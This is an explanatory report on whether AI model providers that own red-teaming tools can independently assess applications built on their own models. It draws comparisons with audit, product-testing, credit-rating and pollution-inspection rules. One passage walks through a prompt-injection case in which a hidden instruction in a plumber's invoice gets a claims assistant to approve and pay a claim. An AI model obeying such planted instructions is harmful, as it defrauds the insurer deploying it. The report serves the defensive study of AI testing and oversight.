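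Of the listed services, designing information systems is the closest to building a claims assistant. An auditor that had installed its client's accounting system would be checking figures its own system had produced, much as OpenAI does when it grades an agent it built in Presence. The EU regulation even covers work that another firm in the auditor's network does for a client's subsidiary outside the EU, and it treats system design, bookkeeping and management there as "incapable of mitigation by any safeguards". By that standard, the customer's right to approve each change in Presence would not make OpenAI an independent assessor.

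### Who may certify a high-risk AI system in the EU

The EU's AI Act has its own independence rules for notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. A home-insurance chatbot will probably never need a notified body, but these rules are the closest existing standard for an independent assessor of AI.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* gives the rules from the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. A notified body must be independent of the provider of the system it assesses (in the Act's terms, usually the company that built the system), of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Neither the body, its top management nor its assessment staff may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also can't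 do other work that might conflict with their independence of judgment, particularly consultancy. A body may still use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations.

OpenAI couldn't meet these conditions for an application built on its own model, because it has an obvious economic interest in the application's success. The conditions would also bar OpenAI from assessing a software firm's claims assistant built on Claude if that assistant competed with OpenAI's own claims product. The ban on consultancy would rule out a common arrangement in AI security, in which one firm tests an application, advises on repairs and tests it again.

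However, Article 31 regulates the body and its people, and has no rule about who made their software. An independent body could run Promptfoo with an OpenAI grader on an OpenAI-based application and perhaps meet all the article's requirements on ownership and consultancy. Its staff would have no stake in the result, but their findings could still reflect the grader's self-preference and blind spots. The article does require the body to have enough in-house competence to evaluate work that outside parties do for it. A regulator could reasonably expect the same competence from a body that leaves its verdicts to a model.

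### Laboratories that manufacturers own

US product safety law is less strict about ownership. Under the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, makers of children's products must send samples to an accredited third-party laboratory. The *Product certification and labeling* section of the U.S. Code defines a third-party laboratory as one that the manufacturer doesn't own, manage or control, but it allows the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to accept a manufacturer's own laboratory if it sits behind a "firewall".

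To accept a firewalled laboratory, the Commission must find that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must have procedures that protect its results from undue influence, tell the Commission immediately if anyone tries to hide or influence them, and ensure that people can report such attempts to the Commission in confidence. CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* explains that firewalled laboratories need the same technical accreditation as independent ones and must train their employees to report pressure. CPSC accepted four firewalled laboratories in 2010, two of which belonged to the toymaker Mattel. That brought the total to 11, when the agency had recognised nearly 250 testing laboratories.

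A similar rule covers information security audits, which are closer to AI testing than toy safety testing is. Under *15 C.F.R. § 1110.502*, an assessor that belongs to the organisation it audits can apply for firewalled status on much the same terms.

Regulators have disagreed about how much control a manufacturer can have over a laboratory before the laboratory needs a firewall. According to CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2013), a laboratory needs one if the manufacturer owns at least 10 per cent of it, shares a parent company with it, or can appoint even one member of its board. Indirect stakes are multiplied, so a manufacturer with 40 per cent of a holding company that owns 20 per cent of a laboratory has an 8 per cent stake in the laboratory. Commissioner Nancy Nord wanted to keep the staff's threshold for board appointments, which was a majority of the board, instead of a single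 member, because nobody had shown that manufacturers were using single appointees to manipulate laboratories. Commissioner Robert Adler replied that a laboratory can't be independent if a customer can force a director on it. But he saw nothing inherently wrong with such a laboratory doing tests, as long as everyone knew about the relationship.

OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo would count as control under either commissioner's view. Their disagreement would matter more for a testing start-up in which a model provider held a small stake or a single board seat.

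The firewall requirement applies only when a laboratory tests its owner's products. A Mattel laboratory is firewalled when it tests Mattel's toys and counts as independent when it tests another company's. Similarly, Promptfoo would need a firewall to test an assistant built by OpenAI but not one built by a competitor. The AI Act also excludes evaluators that compete with the provider. The US definition covers only ties to the manufacturer. If the insurer counts as the manufacturer of its assistant, a laboratory owned by OpenAI could qualify as independent even though OpenAI supplied the model. The AI Act is better suited to products with several suppliers because it covers any operator with an economic interest.

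OpenAI could fairly easily set up a confidential reporting channel for Promptfoo's staff, but it would be harder to reproduce the outside agency that vets a laboratory and can withdraw its accreditation if someone compromises the testing. A firewall also wouldn't change a preference the grader acquired in training. The condition of equal protection might do more if an agency applied it by comparing the provider's grader with an independent one on answers people had already labelled.

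### Whether a provider's verdict should count as certification

The argument for independence is short:

1. Nobody should certify their own work.
2. A provider's testing tool judges an application that contains the provider's own model.
3. So the tool's verdict should not count as certification of that application.

The rule against certifying one's own work is too broad. US law lets manufacturers certify most regulated consumer products based on their own testing, but requires outside laboratories to test children's products. A more defensible rule would be that nobody should be the only one to vouch for their own work when a mistake could seriously harm people who can't check it. That would cover an assistant that handles medical records or refuses claims, but perhaps not one that only gives branch opening hours.

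The claim that the provider is judging its own work is also only partly true. When an OpenAI grader passes a harmful answer from an OpenAI model, OpenAI is judging something it made. If the grader checks whether the insurer gave a lookup tool too much access, OpenAI is mostly judging the insurer's work, so the self-review threat is much weaker, though OpenAI still has a commercial interest in a launch. The argument is therefore strongest for failures that come from the model itself.

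OpenAI could object that Promptfoo is a testing tool, not an audit. Nobody expects Microsoft to be independent of the accounts that people prepare in Excel. The objection is a good one for everyday development, because a developer who runs 40 attacks, fixes two leaks and runs the attacks again mainly needs attacks that find leaks, and can read the transcripts. But unlike Excel, which doesn't judge whether a company's accounts are fair, a grader determines whether an answer is a failure.

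Software makers, like most manufacturers, test their own products. Consumer product law accepts this but keeps responsibility clear. Each certificate must name the manufacturer that issued it and any outside laboratory whose tests it relies on, and certification does not exempt a children's product from having to be safe. A claims assistant's test report could similarly state who owns the tool, which model graded the answers and who supplied the model under test. Readers could then see that the score is the supplier's own evidence.

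The argument that the provider knows its model best is harder to answer, because that knowledge may well produce better attacks. It is a reason to have OpenAI design attacks and disclose known weaknesses, but not to let OpenAI decide which answers pass. Financial auditors also depend on what their clients know, but they write the audit opinion themselves.

Another objection is that many deployers would otherwise test nothing. Suppose an assistant has 100 serious flaws and a lenient tool finds 60. A small company that would have done no testing is better off if it fixes those 60. But an insurer that uses the tool instead of a manual review that would have found 80 is worse off, and it may feel safer because it has a score.

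Product safety law handles the same problem by easing the rules for small manufacturers without exempting the worst hazards. A company with no more than about $1 million in annual revenue from consumer products can get cheaper testing requirements for a product if it makes at most 7,500 units a year. If no practical alternative exists, the Commission has to exempt the company from third-party testing of that product. Neither concession covers lead paint, cribs, pacifiers or small parts that a child could choke on. A similar compromise for AI would let a small firm rely on a provider's tool to check that its chatbot is polite, but not to show that the chatbot keeps patients' records private.

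With the open-source version, the deployer runs the test and can change almost everything about it, so OpenAI isn't certifying anything. This is the best defence of OpenAI's position, but it leaves the insurer with a conflict of interest, because the insurer is now vouching for its own assistant with help from the company that supplied the model. The defence also doesn't apply to Presence, where OpenAI's engineers lead the project.

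These objections justify selling the tools, and probably encouraging small firms to use them, but they give a supervisor no reason to accept the resulting score in place of an independent assessment.

### When a test result becomes assurance

A developer can use a test score to improve an application and later give the same score to a regulator as evidence. The score becomes assurance when someone who didn't run the test relies on it to decide that the application is safe enough. Both Microsoft and OpenAI encourage uses that lead toward this kind of reliance.

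Microsoft lists three intended uses for its safety evaluations in Foundry. Two are development tasks: testing an application before release and adding to a human red team's work. The third is to communicate risks to stakeholders, which customers can do by giving auditors or compliance staff access to the project. When OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal, it listed its planned reporting features under "oversight and accountability" and said they would help organisations trace how results change over time.

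Neither company claims that its tool certifies an application, and it is fine to show test results to an auditor, since auditors work from their clients' records all the time. The international code suggests, but does not require, that accountants consider whether bias or self-interest might have influenced a source and whether relevant information might be missing. An auditor with access to the whole project could read the transcripts, check who set the threshold and send a sample of answers to another grader. The provider's test would then be evidence, and the auditor would still reach an independent conclusion.

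If the auditor receives only a report that 97 per cent of attacks failed, and copies the figure into a compliance file, the audit adds nothing to the grader's verdict. The auditor may have no connection with OpenAI or the insurer, but OpenAI's model judged whether the attacks failed, under the insurer's settings. A supervisor who saw the auditor's name on the file would probably give the figure more weight than it deserved.

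Some AI specialists think an organisation shouldn't provide services to a model's developer and later audit it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this "an obvious caveat" that came out of a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Some participants thought model providers should produce at least the basic risk estimates, which outside evaluators would then check, challenge or extend with their own information.

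This is expert opinion about catastrophic risks, not evidence about the accuracy of chatbot tests. In the conflict Jackson and colleagues describe, an evaluator sells help to a developer, whereas OpenAI is a developer that sells evaluation. The principle is still easy to apply to Presence. On the workshop's view, the insurer could use OpenAI's graders to improve the agent, but would need a different organisation to audit it.

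## What happened in other industries when the assessor had something else to sell

The bans on selling consulting to audit clients are based on the assumption that an assessor who earns other money from a customer will go easier on that customer. Researchers have tested this assumption on company audits and credit ratings, and a related one, that assessors favour whoever hires them, on pollution inspections. The evidence is weakest for auditing, even though its rules are strict.

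### Consulting fees and company audits

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. A year later Enron restated its profits and collapsed. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, 2006).

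The fees don't prove that consulting caused the failure. The audit alone was worth $25 million a year, so Andersen had good reason to keep Enron happy. Staff also moved between the two companies. Researchers needed fee data from many companies to separate these influences, and they got it through a political compromise. By 1999 the big accounting firms earned 66 per cent of their revenue from work other than auditing. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed banning several of these services for audit clients. The firms lobbied hard, and the SEC settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work.

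Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, used companies' disclosures filed between February and June 2001. They looked for two signs that managers had massaged profits: just meeting or beating analysts' forecasts, and large discretionary accruals. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers won't pay their bills, and that the company's ordinary business doesn't explain. Companies that bought more non-audit services showed more of both signs, while companies that paid higher audit fees showed less. Non-audit fees were not linked to meeting other profit targets.

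Investors seem to have worried too. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, shares in companies with unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to do worse than their peers on the day of disclosure. But the fall in share prices doesn't show how the auditors behaved. The link with accruals may also have an innocent explanation. A company in the middle of a merger might buy a lot of advice and report unusual accruals, however strict its auditor.

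DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, used a different measure, the going-concern opinion, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Clients dread these warnings, so a compromised auditor should issue fewer of them. The study found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* reports a similar result for manufacturers in financial trouble, except that higher audit fees were associated with more warnings.

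The third measure was restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. In a letter to the SEC, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2003) described research using fee data from six of the seven largest audit firms, which was much more detailed than the public disclosures. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004) compared companies that restated their accounts with similar companies that didn't, using fees from 1995 to 2000. Fees for designing financial information systems and for internal audit had no significant positive link with restatements, although Congress had banned auditors from selling either service to their audit clients. Restatements were somewhat more common where companies paid for unspecified other services, and less common where they bought tax advice.

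These results conflict less than they seem to, because the measures capture different decisions. An auditor can expect a lawsuit for withholding a going-concern warning about a company that then goes bankrupt, but probably not for accepting a slightly optimistic estimate of bad debts, so the same auditor could be strict about the first and lenient about the second. The measures are also crude. Restatements, for instance, reveal only errors that someone later found. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that earlier researchers found no effect because their measures of audit quality lacked statistical power.

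So the audit evidence neither confirms nor rules out an effect of consulting fees. Collecting more evidence from the same kind of market also became harder. Non-audit work fell from 72 per cent of the fees companies paid accounting firms in 2002 to 42 per cent in 2004, according to figures in CFO, a magazine for finance executives. A change in the disclosure rules explains some of the drop.

A red-team grader's work resembles the bad-debt estimate more than the going-concern warning, because it involves hundreds of borderline decisions, few of which would matter much alone. Like the audited company, the insurer with the claims assistant pays for the test and wants to pass. But the insurer can send the same 200 transcripts to another grader the same afternoon, whereas nobody could cheaply audit Enron a second time. A second grading helps only if someone at the insurer wants an accurate result,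 which Enron's managers presumably didn't want from their audit.

### How an honest assessor can become lenient

At SEC hearings in 2000, the accounting industry's lobbyists said there was no evidence that consulting had tainted any audit. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reply that such evidence would be rare even if the problem were common. They argue that proving consulting tainted a particular audit is nearly as hard as proving smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. And if most of the bias is unconscious, nobody will have left written evidence of it.

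Their explanation starts with ordinary habits of thought. People who want a certain conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine other evidence more critically. They are also more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors spend their time approving accounts that managers have prepared.

Small concessions can then grow. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor doesn't object because doing so would cast doubt on the first decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are hiding what they did. At each step, objecting would start an immediate quarrel with people the auditor works with every day, while a scandal might come only years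 later, if at all. The accounting firm has a reputation to protect, but a partner's career may depend on one client.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested part of this account in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They found that merely being affiliated with an interested party swayed people's judgments. The bias appeared even in private judgments, where participants had clear incentives to be objective, so they apparently believed what they were saying. Such experiments support the first step of the account better than the later ones. The four-year slide is a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and nobody has observed it.

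Nelson, a critic, argued that people should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before reforming it. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform. They disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof, and their disagreement doesn't settle how common the bias is.

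The account applies to people, not to a grader model, which has no clients to disappoint. It could apply to the staff who write Promptfoo's grading instructions, and more strongly to the engineers who build and test an agent in OpenAI Presence. Suppose the agent waits one message too long before passing an urgent call to a person, and the team decides that this is acceptable. A month later it waits two messages too long. Marking that as a failure would raise awkward questions about the earlier decision, so the team may adjust the grading rule instead. The insurer's own developers face a milder temptation, to approve someone else's proposal, whenever they accept a default threshold.

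Unlike most audit judgments, these decisions leave a record that someone can grade again. A reviewer who took no part in them could grade this month's transcripts under the first month's rules and see how much the standard had changed.

### Indian rating agencies that also sold consulting

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Many agencies also sell borrowers other services, such as advice on managing risk. In 2010 India's securities regulator made the agencies disclose which rated companies bought these services.

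*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 bought other services from an agency that rated them. Those 473 had ratings about three notches higher than the others, where one notch is the step from BBB to BBB+. Most of this gap is not evidence of bias, because larger and more profitable companies were more likely to buy such services.

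Baghai and Becker therefore compared ratings of the same company in the same year, one from an agency it paid for other services and one from an agency it didn't. They also adjusted for how strict each agency was each year. The gap shrank to 0.3 notches, about a tenth of its original size. An average of 0.3 could mean that three in ten of these companies got a full extra notch and the rest got none. The more a company paid, the higher its rating tended to be.

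Among companies with the same rating, those that had paid their rating agency for other services defaulted more often over the following year. This is the best reason to think that their higher ratings reflected leniency. If the agency had rated them higher because advising them helped it understand them better, companies with the same rating should have defaulted equally often whether or not they bought advice.

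The effect was largest where an extra notch was worth most. Indian pension insurers, for example, may buy only corporate bonds rated AA− or better. Among companies just below an important cut-off whose agencies disagreed, the paid agency's rating was about one notch higher. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this figure because they picked these companies partly by their ratings, the outcome they were measuring.

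The study is also limited because the consulting contracts were not randomly assigned, and only 19 per cent of the observations came from companies with more than one rating. The true effect may be larger than the measured one, since agencies may have become more careful once they had to disclose the payments. Baghai and Becker also cite a small US sample in which the fees companies paid were not statistically linked to their ratings.

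The Indian rating agencies already had firewalls, and separate subsidiaries sold the other services. Baghai and Becker therefore found leniency despite an organisational separation much like the one a model provider might offer. Their data can't show whether the leniency would have been worse without firewalls, because every agency they studied had them.

Rating agencies are the closest parallel to a model provider that sells safety tests, but the comparison fits some products better than others. A rating agency knows which client pays it and can favour that client. Promptfoo's open-source grader applies the same standard instructions to every user, so its staff can't favour one customer. They could only make it lenient towards everyone, or towards every application that runs on OpenAI's models. The parallel is closer for Presence, where OpenAI's engineers know who the customer is and what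 the contract is worth.

Leniency also benefits everyone involved most when the true result narrowly misses a cut-off, for example when the attack success rate is 6 per cent and the insurer's board will launch the assistant only if it is below 5 per cent. Baghai and Becker's method is easy to copy here. Two graders can mark the same answers, and people can read the disputed transcripts to see which grader was right, so the insurer doesn't have to wait a year for a default.

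### When Standard & Poor's began to charge borrowers

The rating agency Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference in timing to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, with Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's.

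While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or about $51,000 a year at the time. In the version published in 2012, Jiang and colleagues report that ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P or the issuer had the most to gain.

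The benchmark makes it unlikely that the rise came from a change in the economy or in bonds generally, since that should have affected Moody's ratings as well. But it doesn't show which level was correct, and S&P might have been too harsh before the switch. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for something like this. Issuers that pay have a contract with the agency and may share more private information with it, which could explain the higher ratings. In that study, the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and these agencies' default predictions improved relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

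Investors also have interests, so having them pay for ratings may replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which people acting as raters leaned towards the position of the investors who paid them. They did so less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business, but doubts that stopping issuers from choosing and paying the agency would be enough to make ratings accurate.

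The S&P case is mostly evidence about customers who pay to be assessed, and the insurer was already such a customer before OpenAI bought Promptfoo. An independent testing company also loses business if its tool fails too many applications. OpenAI's purchase left that pressure in place and added the owner's interest in selling models. Selling Promptfoo to a company with no models would remove that interest but not the pressure to pass customers' applications.

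The argument about private information also has an equivalent in AI. If OpenAI's tool scored applications built on OpenAI models higher than an outsider's tool did, the reason could be leniency, or OpenAI's staff might know which apparent failures are harmless. Jiang's team could see only that one set of ratings was higher, but people with transcripts can check whether the answers OpenAI's grader passed were safe.

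### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The state's High Court set up this system in 1996 with several safeguards. For example, an auditor could inspect the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

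*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system and left the others under the old one. To learn the true emissions, they sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.

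Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit in 29 per cent of readings. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and other airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Many auditors probably did not measure everything they reported, since plants paid them about 24,000 rupees on average and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

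The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new rules. Better auditors therefore can't explain the change.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary), mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the old system had very high readings, and when Duflo's team capped such extremes, the estimated fall shrank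 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The new system combined four changes, and Duflo and colleagues applied them as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another:

| Change | What it involved | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers, not the plant, chose the auditor | A low fee might not cover the cost of measuring |
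| Central payment | A common fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year | Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor or pay one on the side |
| Re-checks | Engineers repeated 20 per cent of readings without warning | A reputation for leniency would still win customers |
| Pay for accuracy, second year only | Auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely they matched the re-checks | It can't work without re-checks |

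When the last change, pay for accuracy, began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the change may have had an effect, but all the plants in the new system got it at the same time, so something else that affected only them could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the benefits might fade over time, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

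The misreporting in Gujarat seems more deliberate than the unconscious bias that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe. Auditors who invent readings know they are doing it, and the same firms reported more honestly once they had a financial incentive to do so. Money may do less to correct unconscious bias, since participants in the 2010 experiment stayed biased despite incentives for objectivity.

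The experiment is the strongest evidence here that an assessor's incentives change its verdicts, because Duflo's team randomly varied the incentives of professional auditors inspecting real plants. But the auditors had a conflict of interest because the plants chose and paid them, not because they sold anything else. The experiment is therefore more relevant to the insurer's choice of tool and grader than to OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo. An insurer can look for a lenient grader faster than a plant in Gujarat could look for a lenient auditor, since trying a different grader takes minutes.

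Re-checks are also cheaper in AI testing. An independent reader would have to reread 40 of the insurer's 200 transcripts to match the 20 per cent rate. A second grader model could reread all of them, but it may miss some of the same failures as the first, whereas the engineers in Gujarat had instruments. A supervisor who received scores from many companies could also look for the pattern that pointed to false reporting by the auditors, a cluster of results just inside the pass mark. Honest developers could also produce that cluster by fixing their applications until they barely passed. Duflo's team faced the same ambiguity and needed the re-checks to resolve it.

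### Facebook's viewing times

Facebook sold advertising on videos and also measured how long people watched them. In September 2016, advertisers learned that Facebook had overstated the average viewing time for two years (Fortune, 2016).

Rappler's *Facebook apologizes for video metric miscalculation* explains that Facebook calculated average viewing time by dividing the total time people spent watching a video by the number of "views", which it counted only after three seconds. It should have divided by everyone who played the video. Suppose 1,000 people start a video and watch for 6,000 seconds in total, but 400 of them leave within three seconds. The true average is 6 seconds (6,000 / 1,000), but Facebook's formula gives 10 (6,000 / 600), which is 67 per cent too high. The reported overstatement was 60 to 80 per cent, which under this formula means that roughly 38 to 44 per cent of the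 people who started a video left before the three-second mark.

Facebook had disclosed the error on a help page for advertisers some weeks earlier. It revealed the error's size only after large advertising agencies, including Publicis and GroupM, asked for more detail, according to Tubefilter's *Facebook Inflated Average Video View Time Metrics By 60% To 80%* (2016). Facebook said that it had fixed the error and that the error "did not impact billing", according to a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Facebook overestimated average time users spent watching videos*. Advertisers may still have bought more video advertising than they would have with the right figure.

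Facebook was later accused of knowingly inflating the figures (Fortune, 2018), but neither the accusation nor the error itself proves that it meant to mislead anyone. An honest mistake could have lasted two years because it made the product look good. If the formula had understated viewing times, video advertising would have looked like a poor buy, and Facebook's sales staff would probably have asked why. Nobody at the company had the same reason to question a flattering figure. Over time, a seller that corrects unflattering errors faster than flattering ones will end up with figures that favour it, even if every error was innocent.

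Advertisers then asked for outside checks. Facebook already used accredited companies such as Nielsen and comScore for some measurements, but nobody had accredited its internal figures. Fortune (2016) reported in November that the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, had called on Facebook to have these figures accredited by the Media Rating Council, an independent group that audits audience measurement. In February 2017 Facebook agreed to a council audit and promised to supply data on how long each advertisement had appeared, down to the millisecond, according to Fortune (2017). That May, Facebook refunded some advertisers over another incorrect metric.

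A safety score also depends on its denominator, so a tool that leaves out responses it couldn't read can distort the score even if every verdict is correct. Advertisers couldn't recalculate Facebook's average because Facebook held the viewing records. An insurer that runs Promptfoo itself has the transcripts and can recalculate the score. With Presence, the insurer could do so only if it can export the full conversations and grade them elsewhere.

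## Who can find and fix which fault

An insurer that holds the transcripts can recalculate how often its claims assistant fails, but the failure rate won't show which part of the assistant to repair. Several companies supply those parts, and each can repair only what it controls. A supplier also won't try to repair a failure it hasn't seen.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues for dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed to a risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. These criteria can point to different companies. A model provider may be able to prevent a failure it knows nothing about, while the insurer knows about the failure and can't prevent it. (What the law requires of each company is a separate question.)

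### The claims assistant, part by part

Suppose a cloud company hosts the OpenAI model behind the assistant, and the insurer builds the rest.

| Component | Who can change it | Who can see it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI; the insurer can only choose another model or, where OpenAI allows it, train this one further on its own examples | The insurer sees bad answers but not their cause; OpenAI sees them only if it receives the transcripts |
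| Hosting | The cloud company | The cloud company; the insurer notices errors and delays |
| Filter | Its supplier, though the insurer often sets the threshold | The insurer, if it checks both what the filter blocked and what it let through |
| System prompt | The insurer | The insurer, which alone knows what it meant the prompt to achieve |
| Documents | The insurer, and anyone who sends it an attachment | Claims staff who know the current policy wordings |
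| Tools | The insurer, or the company that sells its claims software | Whoever keeps the record of each lookup and payment |
| Human review | The insurer | The insurer, if someone rechecks approved claims |

A provider that doesn't host its own model may see none of the model's failures. Amazon promises customers of Bedrock, its model-hosting service, that it never shares their inputs or outputs with the companies that made the models. This protects policyholders' data, but if Claude leaks a claim file on Bedrock, Anthropic won't learn of it unless the insurer reports it.

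The insurer can also easily blame the model for another component's failure. Google Cloud warns that its safety classifiers don't run when an input or output exceeds the model's length limit. If a policyholder pasted in a document over that limit and got a harmful answer, the insurer might suspect the model without realising that the classifiers had never checked the exchange.

The insurer has most of the control over faults involving tools. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* points out that models have no concept of access control over the data they receive. A better model might withhold a neighbour's claim details, but the reliable fix is to stop the lookup tool from fetching them, which OpenAI can't do.

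Human reviewers can fail without anyone noticing. If the staff who approve payments see only an AI assistant's summary of a plumber's invoice, they will approve the payment even if the summary is wrong, and their approval will look like evidence that the assistant works.

### How faults pass from one component to the next

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim. The filter lets the instruction through because it contains nothing offensive. The model follows it, and the payment tool pays because the amount is below its limit. Staff review only large payments, so they never see this one. The insurer could have prevented the loss with a stricter filter, a more resistant model, a lower payment limit or a wider review.

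Neumann and Singh (2026) call such a chain a cascade in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a crisis response. A moment of stress ends in a formal report, even though each component may have worked roughly as its maker intended.

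Neumann and Singh argue that current tests mostly miss such chains. Tests of a model alone leave out the prompts, documents and tools that a deployer adds. Tests of a whole application usually treat it as a closed box, so they can record that a payment went out wrongly but can't show why. A red-team run on the claims assistant will often be a closed-box test. The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often such chains cause harm.

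Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured how faults interact in a much older and simpler system that wrote captions for photographs. One component listed what was in the picture, another wrote possible captions from the list, and a third picked the best caption. The researchers paid people to correct each component's output by hand, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version.

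| Components that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| The list of things in the picture | 68.0% |
| The possible captions | 59.3% |
| The choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had wrongly expected the list to matter more than the final choice. Some corrections even made captions worse. For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the list included a computer that wasn't there. When people removed it, the caption-writing component described a person instead of a teddy bear, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses.

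The same thing could happen to the insurer. Suppose its prompt tells the assistant to "always help the customer complete the claim", and the old model followed this loosely. If OpenAI improves the model so that it follows instructions more faithfully, the assistant might start coaching people through claims they shouldn't make.

Neither a model's maker nor its customers are well placed to predict faults, because each sees only part of the system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limit the "accountability horizon". A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond them. The maker can't foresee every use of its model, and customers can't see how the maker trained and tested it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows or controls enough of both the model's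 development and its use to assess the risks reliably. They add that providers use standard contracts to keep the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming accountability for what results from its use.

A company that does more of the work can see more of the system. In OpenAI Presence, for example, OpenAI's engineers could probably trace the invoice failure faster than the insurer could. But OpenAI would again be reviewing its own work, and it would have a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed the insurer's policy.

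### What cloud companies leave to the customer

Cloud companies have long published "shared responsibility" charts, which list the security tasks they perform and those they leave to customers. They now publish similar guidance for AI. It mostly covers security, and the division of tasks depends on how much of the application the customer builds.

Microsoft divides an AI system into a platform, an application and the way people use it. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft runs the whole application, including its safety systems. When a customer builds on Azure AI, Microsoft runs the underlying platform and shares responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they leave the customer with the least to design and secure, but customers who use them are probably also the least able to find out why something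 failed.

AWS sorts applications into five "scopes", according to how much of the model and its data the customer owns. Its example of the third scope, a support chatbot that uses the customer's own data and runs on Claude through Bedrock, is nearly the same as the claims assistant. AWS expects customers in this scope to identify the threats to both safety and data security. A customer that buys a finished application mainly has to assess the seller's precautions. AWS handles incidents in Bedrock itself and customers handle those on their own side, according to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*.

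Google Cloud makes customers responsible for securing their applications, testing them regularly for vulnerabilities, monitoring them for incidents and complying with the laws that apply to their business. It separately recommends safety tests suited to each customer's use.

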